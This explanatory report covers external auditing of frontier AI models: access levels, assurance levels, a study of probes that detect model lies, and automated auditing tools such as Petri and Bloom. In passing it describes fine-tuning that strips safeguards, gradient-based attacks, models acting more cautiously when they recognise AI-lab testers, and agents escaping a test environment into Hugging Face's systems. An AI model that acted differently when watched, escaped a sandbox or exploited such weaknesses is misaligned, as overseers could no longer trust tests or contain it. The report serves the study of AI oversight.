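# External auditing of frontier AI models and the detection of delayed, hard-to-reverse harms

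## What an external audit is and which harms it must find

In an external audit of a frontier AI model, a party independent of the company that built the model examines both the model and the company. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as frontier while it is no more than a year behind the best on broad tests of ability. The companies that train these models (the developers) also decide who may use and inspect them, and they largely control what the public hears about the results of inspections.

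Developers test their own models, often with outside help, and publish much of what they find. But nobody required them to run those tests or to report them to a common standard, as Kahn reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026), and customers and governments had to take the results on trust. In finance, an auditor reads a company's confidential books and publishes an opinion on its accounts. Investors who will never see the books can rely on that opinion, with some notorious exceptions. External AI auditing is meant to provide something similar for safety and security.

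### From training to release

Developers train a model by adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, first on very large amounts of text and then on examples and feedback that shape how it answers. During training they save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at one moment. Staff may then use the model inside the company for coding or experiments, sometimes with wider permissions than the public product will have. The developer then releases the model to customers with filters and monitoring. After release, developers continue to change the model, its instructions, its filters and the tools it can use.

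Outsiders could in principle examine a model at every one of these stages, but they have mostly done so shortly before release or after it. Brundage and colleagues report that, around the end of 2025, outside testers rarely got more than a few weeks before release and often only days. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, for example, had access to two pre-release checkpoints of a model and ran four question-and-answer benchmarks on the more recent one. That checkpoint scored higher on a virology test than any model SecureBio had previously tested.

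After release, outsiders can test a model without asking the developer. METR, a nonprofit research organisation, lists fifteen of its evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026 in *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*. Twelve came from partnerships with the developer. The other three, all on Chinese models from the DeepSeek and Qwen families, had no company involvement.

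Outside auditors have found it harder to get access to the earlier stages, which matter because a model can do damage before any customer uses it. METR argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that someone inside the company may misuse an unreleased model, or that an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks through software tools over many steps) may act against the intentions of the people running it. By late 2026, some outside work did cover companies' internal use of their models. In October, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and it has red-teamed the systems OpenAI and Anthropic use to monitor their own agents. Training is still the stage least visible to outsiders. In November 2026, Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, was still arguing that outside evaluation of training runs should become standard.

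### Audit, evaluation and verification

People use "audit", "evaluation" and "red-teaming" loosely, but the differences affect what a result can show. Brundage and colleagues define an evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation that operates it. Scoring a model's answers to a thousand virology questions is an evaluation, whoever does it. Red-teaming is a kind of evaluation in which testers act as attackers and look for ways to make the system fail. It resembles penetration testing in cybersecurity, where a company hires experts to break into its own network. Developers do both in-house, with better access than any outsider, but then the company that wants to launch the product also decides whether the results are good enough to do so.

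Verification is narrower. It means checking whether one specific claim, commitment or property holds, such as the amount of computing power used in a training run.

In an audit, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, then gives others assurance that the organisation's statements are accurate, that it meets the relevant standards, or both. In a *frontier AI* audit, the auditor must also be a third party with deep and secure access to non-public information. The depth of that access is a major factor in the audit's assurance level, which grades how much confidence its conclusions deserve. The auditor's tools include evaluations, documents and interviews.

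An auditor therefore has two jobs, verifying a developer's claims and judging its practices. Suppose a developer states that a filter blocks requests for help with biological weapons. To verify the claim, the auditor checks that the filter exists, runs in the product customers use, and blocks what the developer says it blocks. To judge the practice, the auditor assesses whether the filter is good enough by some standard, such as the developer's own safety policy, a law, or industry best practice. A company can pass the first check and fail the second. The paper's example of a claim too trivial to be worth verifying is "we thought about safety before deploying this system", which could be true even of a reckless launch.

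Both jobs currently face problems. Outsiders have mostly assessed systems rather than verified claims, partly because, according to the same paper, companies have seldom made claims specific enough to verify. In September 2026, Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* found that no standard yet existed for what a rigorous audit involves.

METR's early work shows how much a test differs from an audit. METR examined GPT-4 and Claude in the spring of 2023, and outsiders began calling this an audit. METR rejected that description in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*. It had worked under a confidentiality agreement, with no right or duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. Nobody had formally agreed that the findings would inform the decision to release the models, and METR also lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation.

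Brundage and colleagues write that frontier AI auditing, as they define it, did not yet exist at the end of 2025, although they also count METR's review of an Anthropic risk report among the first audits at the lowest of their four assurance levels. Their definition is best read as a target. Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce helped write the paper, and they would like the access it calls for.

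### Who does the work

METR studies the most advanced AI agents to learn whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. It takes no money from AI companies but accepts free use of their models. Apollo Research's main concern, according to its *About Apollo* page, is scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its makers did not intend. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, builds open technology for understanding AI systems. SecureBio tests models for biological capabilities relevant to biosecurity and checks whether the safeguards against misuse work.

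Two of the bodies belong to governments. The UK's AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, has been building its testing team since November 2023. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* explains that the institute designs and runs evaluations to give governments an empirical understanding of frontier AI safety. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also tests models before release. Brundage and colleagues credit the two with finding safety problems that developers then addressed before launch.

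Brundage's institute, AVERI, is not on this list. It promotes audits and works on standards for them, but he told Kahn that it does not want to conduct any.

### Four categories of risk

Brundage and colleagues propose four categories of risk for auditors to look for, limited to risks where a company's action or inaction links directly to the harm. *Intentional misuse* is the use of a model by malicious people, for example to carry out a cyberattack or get help with a biological weapon. *Unintended system behaviour* covers systems that go wrong without anyone intending it, because they are incompetent or pursue the wrong goal. It includes loss of control over an AI system, which some other taxonomies treat as a separate category. *Information security* covers theft and tampering, including the theft of model weights or customer data. *Emergent social phenomena* arise between people and AI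 systems and don't fit well under either misuse or malfunction. The paper's examples include emotional dependence on a chatbot, psychosis that AI induces or enables, and the facilitation of self-harm.

To check the list, they went through the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database. The four categories covered every entry except those that involved no frontier system (such as those about Waymo's self-driving cars) and those that involved no very significant harm. This gives the list some support, but an incident log includes only harms that somebody has already noticed and traced to an AI system, so it is a poor test of whether the list misses slow harms.

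The paper deliberately excludes some slow harms that it calls structural risks, which arise when AI reshapes the world around it. For example, people may lose analytical skills as they hand that work over to AI, or society may grow more vulnerable to power cuts. The omission is understandable, because no single company's conduct leads directly to such outcomes and a company audit is not well suited to them.

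The rules an auditor might judge a company against also have gaps. In the paper's comparison, developers' policies and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI only partly cover emergent social phenomena, while the frontier AI laws of California and New York leave them out. An auditor who checked a company against those two laws alone would have no reason to ask about emotional dependence.

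### How soon a harm shows, and whether anyone can undo it

The four categories sort harms by where they come from, but whether an audit can catch a harm in time depends more on how soon the harm shows and how far anyone can undo it. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Apollo Research, 2025) offers a partial precedent. It places scenarios on one axis for severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and another for persistence (how difficult it is to interrupt the course of the harm). Interrupting a harm doesn't necessarily undo it, since an operator can stop an agent halfway through deleting a company's files and still be unable to recover the deleted ones.

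| | Someone can undo it | Hard or impossible to undo |
|---|---|---|
| **Shows within hours or days** | AI-written code crashes on its first run, and the programmer restores the old version | An agent permanently deletes critical files that have no backup |
| **Shows after months or years** | A security hole in AI-written code goes unnoticed until a review finds it, and a patch closes it before any attacker gets in | A thief copies a model's weights unnoticed, and nobody can recall the copies |

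Three of these four examples are unintended behaviour, so a risk's category is a poor guide to its place in the table. The fourth is plausible, since Brundage and colleagues count at least two frontier developers that have lost AI research secrets to theft, and they think there are probably many similar cases the public does not know about.

How reversible a harm is can change with circumstances. Deleted files are easy to restore if there is a backup. The harm from a security hole is reparable only until an attacker finds the hole, and every month it goes unnoticed gives attackers another month to look. Reversibility therefore depends partly on detection lag, the time from the event that causes a harm to its recognition by someone able to act. A long lag can by itself make a reparable harm hard to reverse.

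### What a test before release can see

A test before release can catch a harm only if its cause is already in the system and appears in response to the tester's questions. This can work tolerably well for harms in the upper row of the table. For example, a tester can give an agent a sealed-off computer full of files and watch whether it deletes them. For harms in the lower row, a tester can at best find a contributing cause, such as insecure code that leads to a break-in two years later. Emotional dependence may take weeks of conversation with a real person to develop, but according to Brundage and colleagues, outside assessments typically cover only harms that appear in a single use of a system. They also describe the worst thing a test finds as only a lower bound on the worst the system could do.

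Some causes of harm do not exist yet on the day of the test. A developer may later connect a new tool, relax a filter or route some users to a different model, and any of these can alter the risk in ways the test report does not cover. The same paper describes the assessments of 2025 as one-off snapshots, and companies often updated their systems without giving outsiders access to test them again.

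Other causes are present but hard to see. According to the description of the laboratory's research in 3Blue1Brown's recruiting page, *Transluce*, many behaviours of language models occur rarely and are difficult to detect before deployment. If a model does something harmful in one conversation in a million, a tester who runs ten thousand conversations has about a 1% chance of seeing it. Once the public has held a hundred million conversations with the model, it will have happened about a hundred times.

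A model's behaviour may also depend on who is asking. In August 2026 Transluce reported an experiment that varied the identity a model saw while keeping the tasks the same. According to Krywko, models tended to answer people who appeared to work at AI laboratories more cautiously, with longer and more critical reasoning. The effects were small on average. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person. That sign is no longer visible in newer models, so a tester is less likely to notice that a model is behaving differently than it would with an ordinary user.

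## What auditors are allowed to see

An auditor who can only send a model questions has a harder job than one who can look inside it. Researchers usually distinguish black-box access (outputs only), grey-box access (some internal signals, such as the probabilities behind an output) and white-box access (the weights, and the activations, which are the numbers a model computes on the way to an answer). *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) adds outside-the-box access, or information about how the developer built, tested and deployed the model.

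At the time, the publicly known outside audits of leading models had relied on black-box access and a few documents. Casper and his co-authors argued that this was too little. Three of them worked at Apollo Research, which would gain from deeper access, but they argue mainly from what each testing method requires, which readers can check.

### Outputs only

With black-box access, an auditor chooses the inputs and reads the outputs. If the model writes a working cyberattack, the auditor has shown that it can, but a failure to write one is much weaker evidence that it can't. An auditor can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so, as Casper and colleagues point out, no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. The results also depend on which inputs the auditor thinks to try. A developer that knows the test questions can train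 the model to do well on them without fixing the underlying flaw. Asking the model to explain its decisions doesn't help much, because language models' explanations tend not to match how they reached their answers.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, are more positive about black-box access. They see it as the minimum for an informative audit because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system under audit. It works whatever the system's internal design, is easy to repeat, and avoids some of the risks of deeper access. They also say the results are guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice, which seems too strong given Transluce's finding that models tended to answer people from AI laboratories more cautiously. But Cen and Alur disagree with Casper and colleagues less than their papers' titles suggest. They leave open when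 an audit needs more than outputs, and Casper and colleagues do not deny that outputs are useful.

### Probabilities, reasoning text and unguarded versions

A language model writes by computing a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and then picking a token. An auditor who sees only the finished text has to run the same query many times to estimate how often the model would give a certain answer. Seeing the probabilities lets the auditor make a more precise estimate from fewer runs, which is useful when time is short. The probabilities don't show why the model is more likely to give one answer than another.

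Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. The raw text of that reasoning helps auditors distinguish a model that cannot do a task from one that can but declines, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). It may also contain a plan that never appears in the final answer. Written reasoning need not match what the model computed, so signs of misbehavior in it are stronger evidence than their absence.

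Developers can also give auditors a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, and can switch off the classifiers that screen inputs and outputs. The auditor can then judge what the model would do for someone who got past its safeguards. Without this access, a low score on questions about biological weapons may mean only that the filter worked. An auditor who can test the model with and without its filters can also work out how much of its safety depends on them.

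### Fine-tuning, weights and activations

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on a chosen set of examples. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers almost entirely undid a language model's safety measures by fine-tuning it on a small number of harmful examples. An auditor who may fine-tune can check whether a model lacks a dangerous ability or has it but doesn't normally show it. This check matters most when an attacker could also fine-tune the model, because the developer has published the weights, a thief has taken them, or the company sells fine-tuning as a service.

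An auditor who has the weights can also calculate gradients, which show how a small change to the input would change the output. The auditor can follow them step by step towards an input that makes the model fail, instead of guessing. This works very well on image models, where each pixel can change by a tiny amount. Text can't change in such small steps, but researchers have found ways around this. Some of the resulting attacks look like gibberish, so a human tester would be very unlikely to think of them.

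An outsider without access to a model's weights can partly compensate by building an attack on an openly available model and trying it on the closed one. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 began this way. But the method works only if both models share the weakness.

White-box access also lets auditors alter a model's activations directly. Some failures are easier to trigger this way than through any prompt, so auditors can be more confident in a model that stays safe under these changes than in one that has only passed tests with unusual prompts.

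Reading a model's activations can provide some evidence that a flaw is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who worries that a model tells conservatives and liberals what each wants to hear. An auditor with black-box access can only try examples and compare the answers, but one with white-box access can also train a classifier to predict the user's politics from the activations. If the classifier fails, the model probably lacks the information it would need to pander. The reasoning is sound, but the classifier may fail because it is a poor one, and a capable model's activations will often encode a user's politics whether or not the model panders. Casper and colleagues themselves describe such methods as imperfect.

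### Training data and internal documents

Before testing a model, an auditor with access to its training data can see what it may have learned. Researchers who searched widely used public training sets found hateful and sexual material, including material related to child abuse, that others had overlooked. The auditor can also check whether the data included the test questions, in which case a high score may reflect memorization.

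Internal documents mainly help auditors decide where to look. Auditors who know what the developer has already tested can focus on what it hasn't, and knowing where it took shortcuts helps them identify what might be wrong. Staff interviews and company records can provide more information.

Charnock and colleagues grade how much a developer discloses. For internal test results, the low end is a bare assertion. OpenAI, for example, once told METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own. The high end is full reports and transcripts, which an auditor could use to check whether such a statement is true.

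Auditors need time to use their access, so Charnock and colleagues treat the length of an evaluation as part of access. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. In that time, evaluators can run existing tests but can seldom design new ones or find out why a test failed.

### Access levels for the EU code

Developers that sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice commit to giving outside evaluators "appropriate" access. The code does not define this access, except that it may follow "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" processes. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed an access level for each of the three.

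| Level | Access to the model | Information and time | Standard in the code | Might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AL1** | Queries to several versions, including helpful-only ones; raw reasoning text; classifiers on or off | Basic facts about training and deployment, with more on safeguards; at least 20 working days | Best practice | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| **AL2** | Also output probabilities, fine-tuning on the auditor's own data, and the classifiers' responses | Also detailed test methods and deployment settings; at least 20 working days | State of the art | A significant jump in ability |
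| **AL3** | Also full access to activations and gradients, and to the classifiers themselves | Also full internal reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data; more than 20 working days | More innovative | A step change in ability, where the decision to release depends on the results |

The match with the code is their own interpretation, and they warned that following "best practice" may not be enough to comply. They considered AL2 clearly within reach of frontier developers, but for AL3 they wrote that no outside evaluator had yet piloted white-box access on a closed model. Their minimum of 20 working days was already demanding at a time when a week was the standard.

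Papers define these access levels differently. Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning on the auditor's own data as grey-box access, whereas Casper and colleagues count it as white-box. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) adopts the three levels but moves raw reasoning text and system prompts (the developer's standing instructions to a model) from AL1 to AL2. If a report lists only "AL1 access", readers therefore can't tell whether the auditor saw the model's reasoning. Casper and colleagues had already asked auditors to publish what access they had and which methods they used, and such a list would be more informative than a level.

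### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which depend on how long the audit lasts, how much of the company the auditors examine and how much they rely on the company's own claims, as well as on their access to the model.

| Level | Length | Access to models | What auditors could still miss | Ready when, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
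| **AAL-1, limited** | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, output probabilities, reasoning text, filters on or off | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | Already achievable |
| **AAL-2, moderate** | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems, with all safeguards removable; samples of training logs and data | Problems in areas they did not sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
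| **AAL-3, high** | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring; compromised hardware | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| **AAL-4, very high** | Continuous | All of the above, with tamper-evident logs and checks on the hardware itself | Methods of evasion that nobody has foreseen | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

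At AAL-1, auditors take the company's statements largely at face value. They might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves, rerunning a sample of the company's internal tests and checking that the model they examined is the one customers use. This should expose sloppiness and cherry-picked results, but auditors still assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them.

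AAL-3 relies much less on that trust. Auditors may look into any system or decision and follow major training runs as they happen. AAL-4 assumes a well-resourced company that will cheat if it can, so it adds unannounced inspections, several independent audit teams and rewards for whistleblowers. Brundage and colleagues envision using it for purposes such as checking compliance with an agreement between the United States and China.

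A January 2026 paper recommended AAL-1 as the floor for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Its summary describes both AAL-3 and AAL-4 as not yet feasible, but its detailed discussion calls AAL-3 "very difficult" and only AAL-4 infeasible. The dates in its table for both levels assume that significant investment begins soon. Its cost estimates, which are very uncertain, are $300,000–$600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, around $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the top two levels.

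The numbers on the two scales do not correspond. An AAL-1 auditor already sees output probabilities, which Charnock and colleagues reserve for AL2. More importantly, an auditor could have AL3 access to one model for six weeks and still fall far short of AAL-3, because that model's weights would not reveal that the company had a second, undisclosed model.

### How much extra access is worth

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, published on 25 November 2026, Goyal, Cen and Ho measured how much an audit improves with more access, and whether more queries or computing power could give the auditor the same benefit. Developers and auditors argue about access as if more of it always made an audit better.

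The researchers simulated the auditor with a probe, a small neural network trained to carry out one audit task on a target model. They varied three resources together. *Access* ranged from the target's output alone, to its output probabilities or raw score, to a growing number of its hidden layers (the successive stages of computation between input and output), starting with the one nearest the output. *Data* was the number of queries or transcripts available to the auditor. *Compute* was the size of the probe. They trained and tested each combination 64 times with different random starting points. Where two combinations performed equally well, one resource could substitute for another.

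**Estimating a fairness gap.** The first task was to estimate how differently a model treats two groups of people, which Goyal and colleagues define as

gap = | average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 0 |

Researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data to have gaps of different sizes. The probe received between 4 and 100 queries with the model's responses and estimated the gap from them. Enlarging the probe cut the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. With a reasonably large probe, adding queries cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10. Giving the probe more access to the model cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a property of the outputs, so an auditor with enough outputs can estimate it well without looking inside the model.

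**Catching a dishonest answer.** In the second task, the developer sometimes cheated by answering a question about one case with the model's response to a similar case that it had decided the other way, as if a lender were asked for one applicant's score and gave another's. The researchers chose substitutes on which the model was about equally confident, to make the swap hard to spot. They used 1,500 small classifiers.

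The metric for this task is AUROC, the probability that the probe rates a randomly chosen manipulated response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The probe stayed at about 0.50 when it was given only the model's yes-or-no prediction, regardless of the probe's size or the number of queries. Averaged over all amounts of data and compute, AUROC rose by 0.08 when the probe was also given the raw score behind the prediction, by 0.06 with the last hidden layer and by 0.05 with the first, while the middle layer added almost nothing. Those gains bring the average to roughly 0.7, which is still weak detection. More queries helped up to about 100 per model.

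The experiment also tested only a fairly simple form of cheating, in which the developer handed over real activations from the wrong case and did not try to forge any. Goyal and colleagues expect forgery to be harder when auditors see many layers, but they did not test this.

**Detecting lies.** Only the third task used language models, four openly available ones with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The transcripts came from an existing collection in which models are instructed either to answer truthfully or to deceive, and are asked whether a statement is true. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise got right. The probe was given the question and the reply but not the instruction. AUROC here is the chance that the probe ranks a random lie above a random honest reply.

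| | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| **No hidden layers** | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| **One hidden layer** | 0.92 | 0.98 |

(The paper gives the top-left figure only indirectly, as a gain of about 0.17 from the extra transcripts.)

An auditor with 100 transcripts and access to one hidden layer scored 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 scored with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. Nearly all the benefit came from the layer closest to the output. Each further layer added 0.01 or less on average, and a probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 with the full set of transcripts.

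The averages hide large differences between models. With the reply text alone, scores ranged from 0.78 on Mistral to 0.91 on Gemma, so more access could raise the score much further on Mistral. Mistral was also the only model on which extra transcripts could make up for missing hidden layers. An access rule calibrated on Gemma might therefore be too lax for Mistral.

The researchers then tried the same probes on three kinds of lie that were not in the training data. In the first, a model denied knowing an answer after the user stated a harmful purpose. In the second, it picked a different answer from the one it gave under neutral conditions. In the third, it claimed the opposite of its established description of itself. With the most data and full access, the average score fell from 0.99 on familiar lies to 0.67 on new ones. On the changed answers, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no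 better than guessing, at 0.49 and 0.47.

More data and access did not reliably fix this. Once the probe could see hidden layers, training it on more transcripts usually made it slightly worse at detecting new lies, and more access also made it worse on the changed answers. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes had partly learned to recognise a model that had been told to lie. This is plausible, and it is a serious problem for auditors, who can easily tell a model to lie but care most about the lies it tells without being instructed to. The 0.67 is more relevant for that purpose, though even that figure comes from lies that researchers had already collected and labelled.

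The experiment supports Casper and colleagues' view that internal access can reveal things outputs do not. Goyal and colleagues also mention an earlier auditing game in which a team with access to weights and training data found a hidden objective, while a team limited to queries did not. But the experiment does not show that access to one hidden layer is enough for an audit. The deepest access it included was reading activations, so it did not test the value of gradients, fine-tuning or training data. Two of its three tasks used tiny classifiers with five inputs each. A better probe might also have extracted more information from the same access, so Goyal and colleagues describe their scores as a lower bound.

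It does undermine the case for a single access requirement for all audits. An auditor who wants to measure bias in a hiring tool may do better to ask for 10,000 free queries than for the weights. But an auditor who suspects the company of faking its answers cannot make up for a lack of access to the model's internals by asking more questions.

### Trade secrets and model theft

Developers have a serious reason to resist giving auditors deeper access, because a frontier model's weights are among the most valuable things they own, and a thief who copied them could run the model without its safeguards. Some other objections have been less convincing. While lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would "always be better methods" of verifying an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, and gave auditing inputs and outputs as an example. Casper and colleagues,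 who quote the claim, call it unsubstantiated.

The fullest account of the security risks is the May 2026 report by Hurel and colleagues for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. Google supported that project too, although the report comes out against blanket restrictions. It drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts and sorts the risks into seven categories:

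- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its abilities from knowledge of how the developer made it
- tampering with the model
- bypassing its safeguards
- accidental exposure
- stolen login credentials
- access that stays open after the audit ends

The report then rates how far each kind of access contributes to each risk. It rates permission to *change* a model's internals as the most dangerous, since an intruder could plant a backdoor or remove safety controls. Queries rank near the bottom, but a competitor can still train a copycat model on enough of the answers. Output probabilities can also reveal details such as a model's size. Hurel and colleagues call their ratings indicative and acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical.

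Most of their real-world examples do not involve auditors. The closest is from February 2023, when Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers and the complete weights ended up on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. That case is a good argument against sending weights to outsiders, but a much weaker one against letting outsiders work with weights that stay with the developer.

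Casper and colleagues propose several ways to let auditors study a model's internals without giving them a copy of the model. The auditor could send an analysis to the developer's servers, which would run it on the model and return only the results, an arrangement they call *de facto* white-box access. The auditor could practise on a mock model first. The difficulty is deciding which results are safe to return. A small subset of the weights would probably reveal little, whereas certain combinations of weights and activations might let someone reconstruct the model. Casper and colleagues therefore want a process for settling disputes about individual requests, and they describe the design of such interfaces as an open problem.

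Auditors could also work in a secure room at the developer's premises. International inspectors already do this at nuclear facilities, and financial auditors handle confidential records under contracts and professional rules. Casper and colleagues add that a company's own employees may be a greater danger to its secrets than auditors are, because competitors regularly try to hire them. Hurel and colleagues recommend further controls, including session logs, security checks on staff, environments that block file exports, and credentials that expire automatically.

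Running tests in a secure enclave could reduce how much auditors and developers need to trust each other. An enclave is a sealed-off part of a computer chip where a program can work on data without exposing it to the people running the machine. The auditor could test a model there without being able to copy it, and without the developer seeing the test questions. Brundage and colleagues want tests hidden from developers because a developer that can watch them can train its next model to pass. OpenMined, which makes software for this purpose, has tried the approach with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute on Nvidia chips. As of January 2026, the trials had covered only small systems that were not in commercial use. Charnock and colleagues think such tools need to become more efficient and less cumbersome before anyone can rely on them at scale.

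Secure-access methods weaken the case for refusing access, but they do not oblige a developer to grant it. In the summer of 2026, METR investigated how OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Its three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices, where the company could control what left the building. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers still could not query the main model involved.

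## Testing behaviour, and what a clean result proves

Whatever access auditors get, much of their evidence comes from giving a model tasks and judging what it does. To reach a conclusion about real use, they have to define the failure they are looking for, choose tasks, draw out that behaviour, score the results and generalise from them. A mistake at any of these steps can give an unsafe model a clean result.

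### One test from claim to conclusion

Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (its published account of the model's tests) that the model was the least prone of the Claude models to self-preferential bias, the tendency to favour itself when making a choice. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) retested this claim with a new tool of the same name. The tool is Anthropic's own, so the retest was not independent.

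They defined the bias with a written description and four sample conversations in which Claude Sonnet 4 showed it. A language model then wrote scenarios that each asked for a subjective decision and tied one option to the model under test. Four Claude models each went through three sets of 50 scenarios, with another model playing the user. A judge model read every conversation and scored it from 1 to 10 for how strongly the bias appeared. Bloom usually counts a score of 7 or more as a case of the behaviour being tested.

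The four models ranked in the same order as in the system card, although the absolute scores differed. This is decent evidence of how the models compare on tasks of this kind. A customer can't infer from it how often a model would favour itself at work, because the researchers wrote the scenarios to provoke the bias and real users may seldom pose such choices. Claude Sonnet 4 showed less bias when it had more room to reason, mostly because it identified the conflict of interest and declined to judge its own option. A customer who runs it with less reasoning could therefore see more bias than the tester did.

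The result also depends on the judge. Gupta and colleagues scored 40 conversations by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. The best, Claude Opus 4.1, had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human scores, where 1 means identical ordering. They had refined the judge's instructions partly in response to that model's mistakes, so 0.86 may somewhat overstate its agreement with the human scores.

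### Weak elicitation

Elicitation is the effort a tester puts into making a model show its full ability or its worst behaviour. In tests of ability, poor elicitation nearly always makes a model look less capable than it is, because a vague prompt, a missing tool or a limit of one attempt can make a capable model fail but won't make an incapable one succeed.

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) reports tests of two openly available models, GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2, which the researchers accessed through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many companies' models. Both models often got the format of tool calls wrong, so they could not act effectively in the tests. A low score for harmful actions would be weak evidence about how either model behaves, since a user who fixed the formatting would have a more capable agent than the one Anthropic tested.

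Bad behaviour can also stay hidden because of the model used to test for it. Gupta and colleagues instructed models to show particular quirks, then had four other models act out the same test scenarios with them. For a quirk called "increasing pep", most of the testing models produced a gap of about 6 points between the quirky model and a normal one. With GPT-5 as the tester, the gap was only 1 point, so an auditor who used GPT-5 alone would have nearly missed the quirk.

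Planting a known flaw in a model is a good way to check a test. Bloom distinguished models given a quirk from the normal model for nine out of ten quirks. The exception was self-promotion, which the transcripts showed the normal model did about as much.

### Automated auditors

People can write and read only so many test conversations. Anthropic points out that fixed tests also go out of date, because they can end up in the training data of new models or become too easy. Petri and Bloom address both problems by having language models run the tests.

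A researcher using Petri writes a short instruction, called a seed, for an auditor model. A seed might tell the auditor to pose as a hospital administrator and give the target model a chance to switch off a monitoring system. The auditor builds the scenario, invents the tools, and talks to the target over many turns. It can rewind the conversation and try another approach. A judge model then scores each transcript on 36 default dimensions, and the researcher reads the most worrying transcripts.

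In the first published run of Petri, Anthropic used 111 seeds on 14 models, with five models taking turns as auditor and judge. This produced 555 transcripts and 2,775 sets of scores for each model tested. The transcripts included deception, cooperation with misuse and attempts to undermine oversight. Petri is meant for this kind of broad search, whereas Bloom measures how often a single behaviour appears across many scenarios.

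Automated auditors have their own weaknesses. Early versions of Petri's auditor asked leading questions, gave up after a refusal, or pressured the target into behaviour that mattered only if it arose unprompted. Anthropic improved the balance between pushing too hard and giving up too soon, but still called it imperfect. It also found that current models are not very good at inventing test strategies, so people still have to supply most of the ideas. Petri tests many variations on those ideas, but it may never test for a kind of failure that nobody thought of.

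Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) raised the number of seeds to 181 and made the scenarios more realistic, since a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. Some models then took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. After reading the transcripts, the researchers concluded that this was probably because some models had missed the opportunities to misbehave, which now came later and among more mundane material. Those models' better scores were therefore not evidence of better behaviour.

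The averages are also hard to interpret because a model's deception score depends on how many seeds give it a reason to deceive, a number Anthropic calls largely arbitrary. Petri can show that one model deceives more than another on the same seeds, but its scores don't measure how often a model deceives in actual use.

Petri's third version has an add-on called Dish, which runs the target model with the same software and standing instructions that models have in real use. The tool results are still simulated, according to *How Dish Differs from Petri* by Meridian Labs, the evaluation nonprofit that now develops Petri. Anthropic handed over development so that people outside the company would see Petri's results as neutral.

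### No failures in n tests

Suppose a tester avoids all these problems, runs n tests and finds no failure. Let p be the true chance of failure in one use. The chance that a single test is clean is 1 − p, and if the tests are independent, the chance that all n are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is approximately

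p = 3/n

| Clean tests | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day this allows at a billion uses a day |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

A model with 10,000 clean tests may never fail, but those tests cannot rule out 300,000 failures a day. That risk may be acceptable if a failure is a wrong restaurant recommendation, but it clearly isn't if a failure is usable help with a biological weapon.

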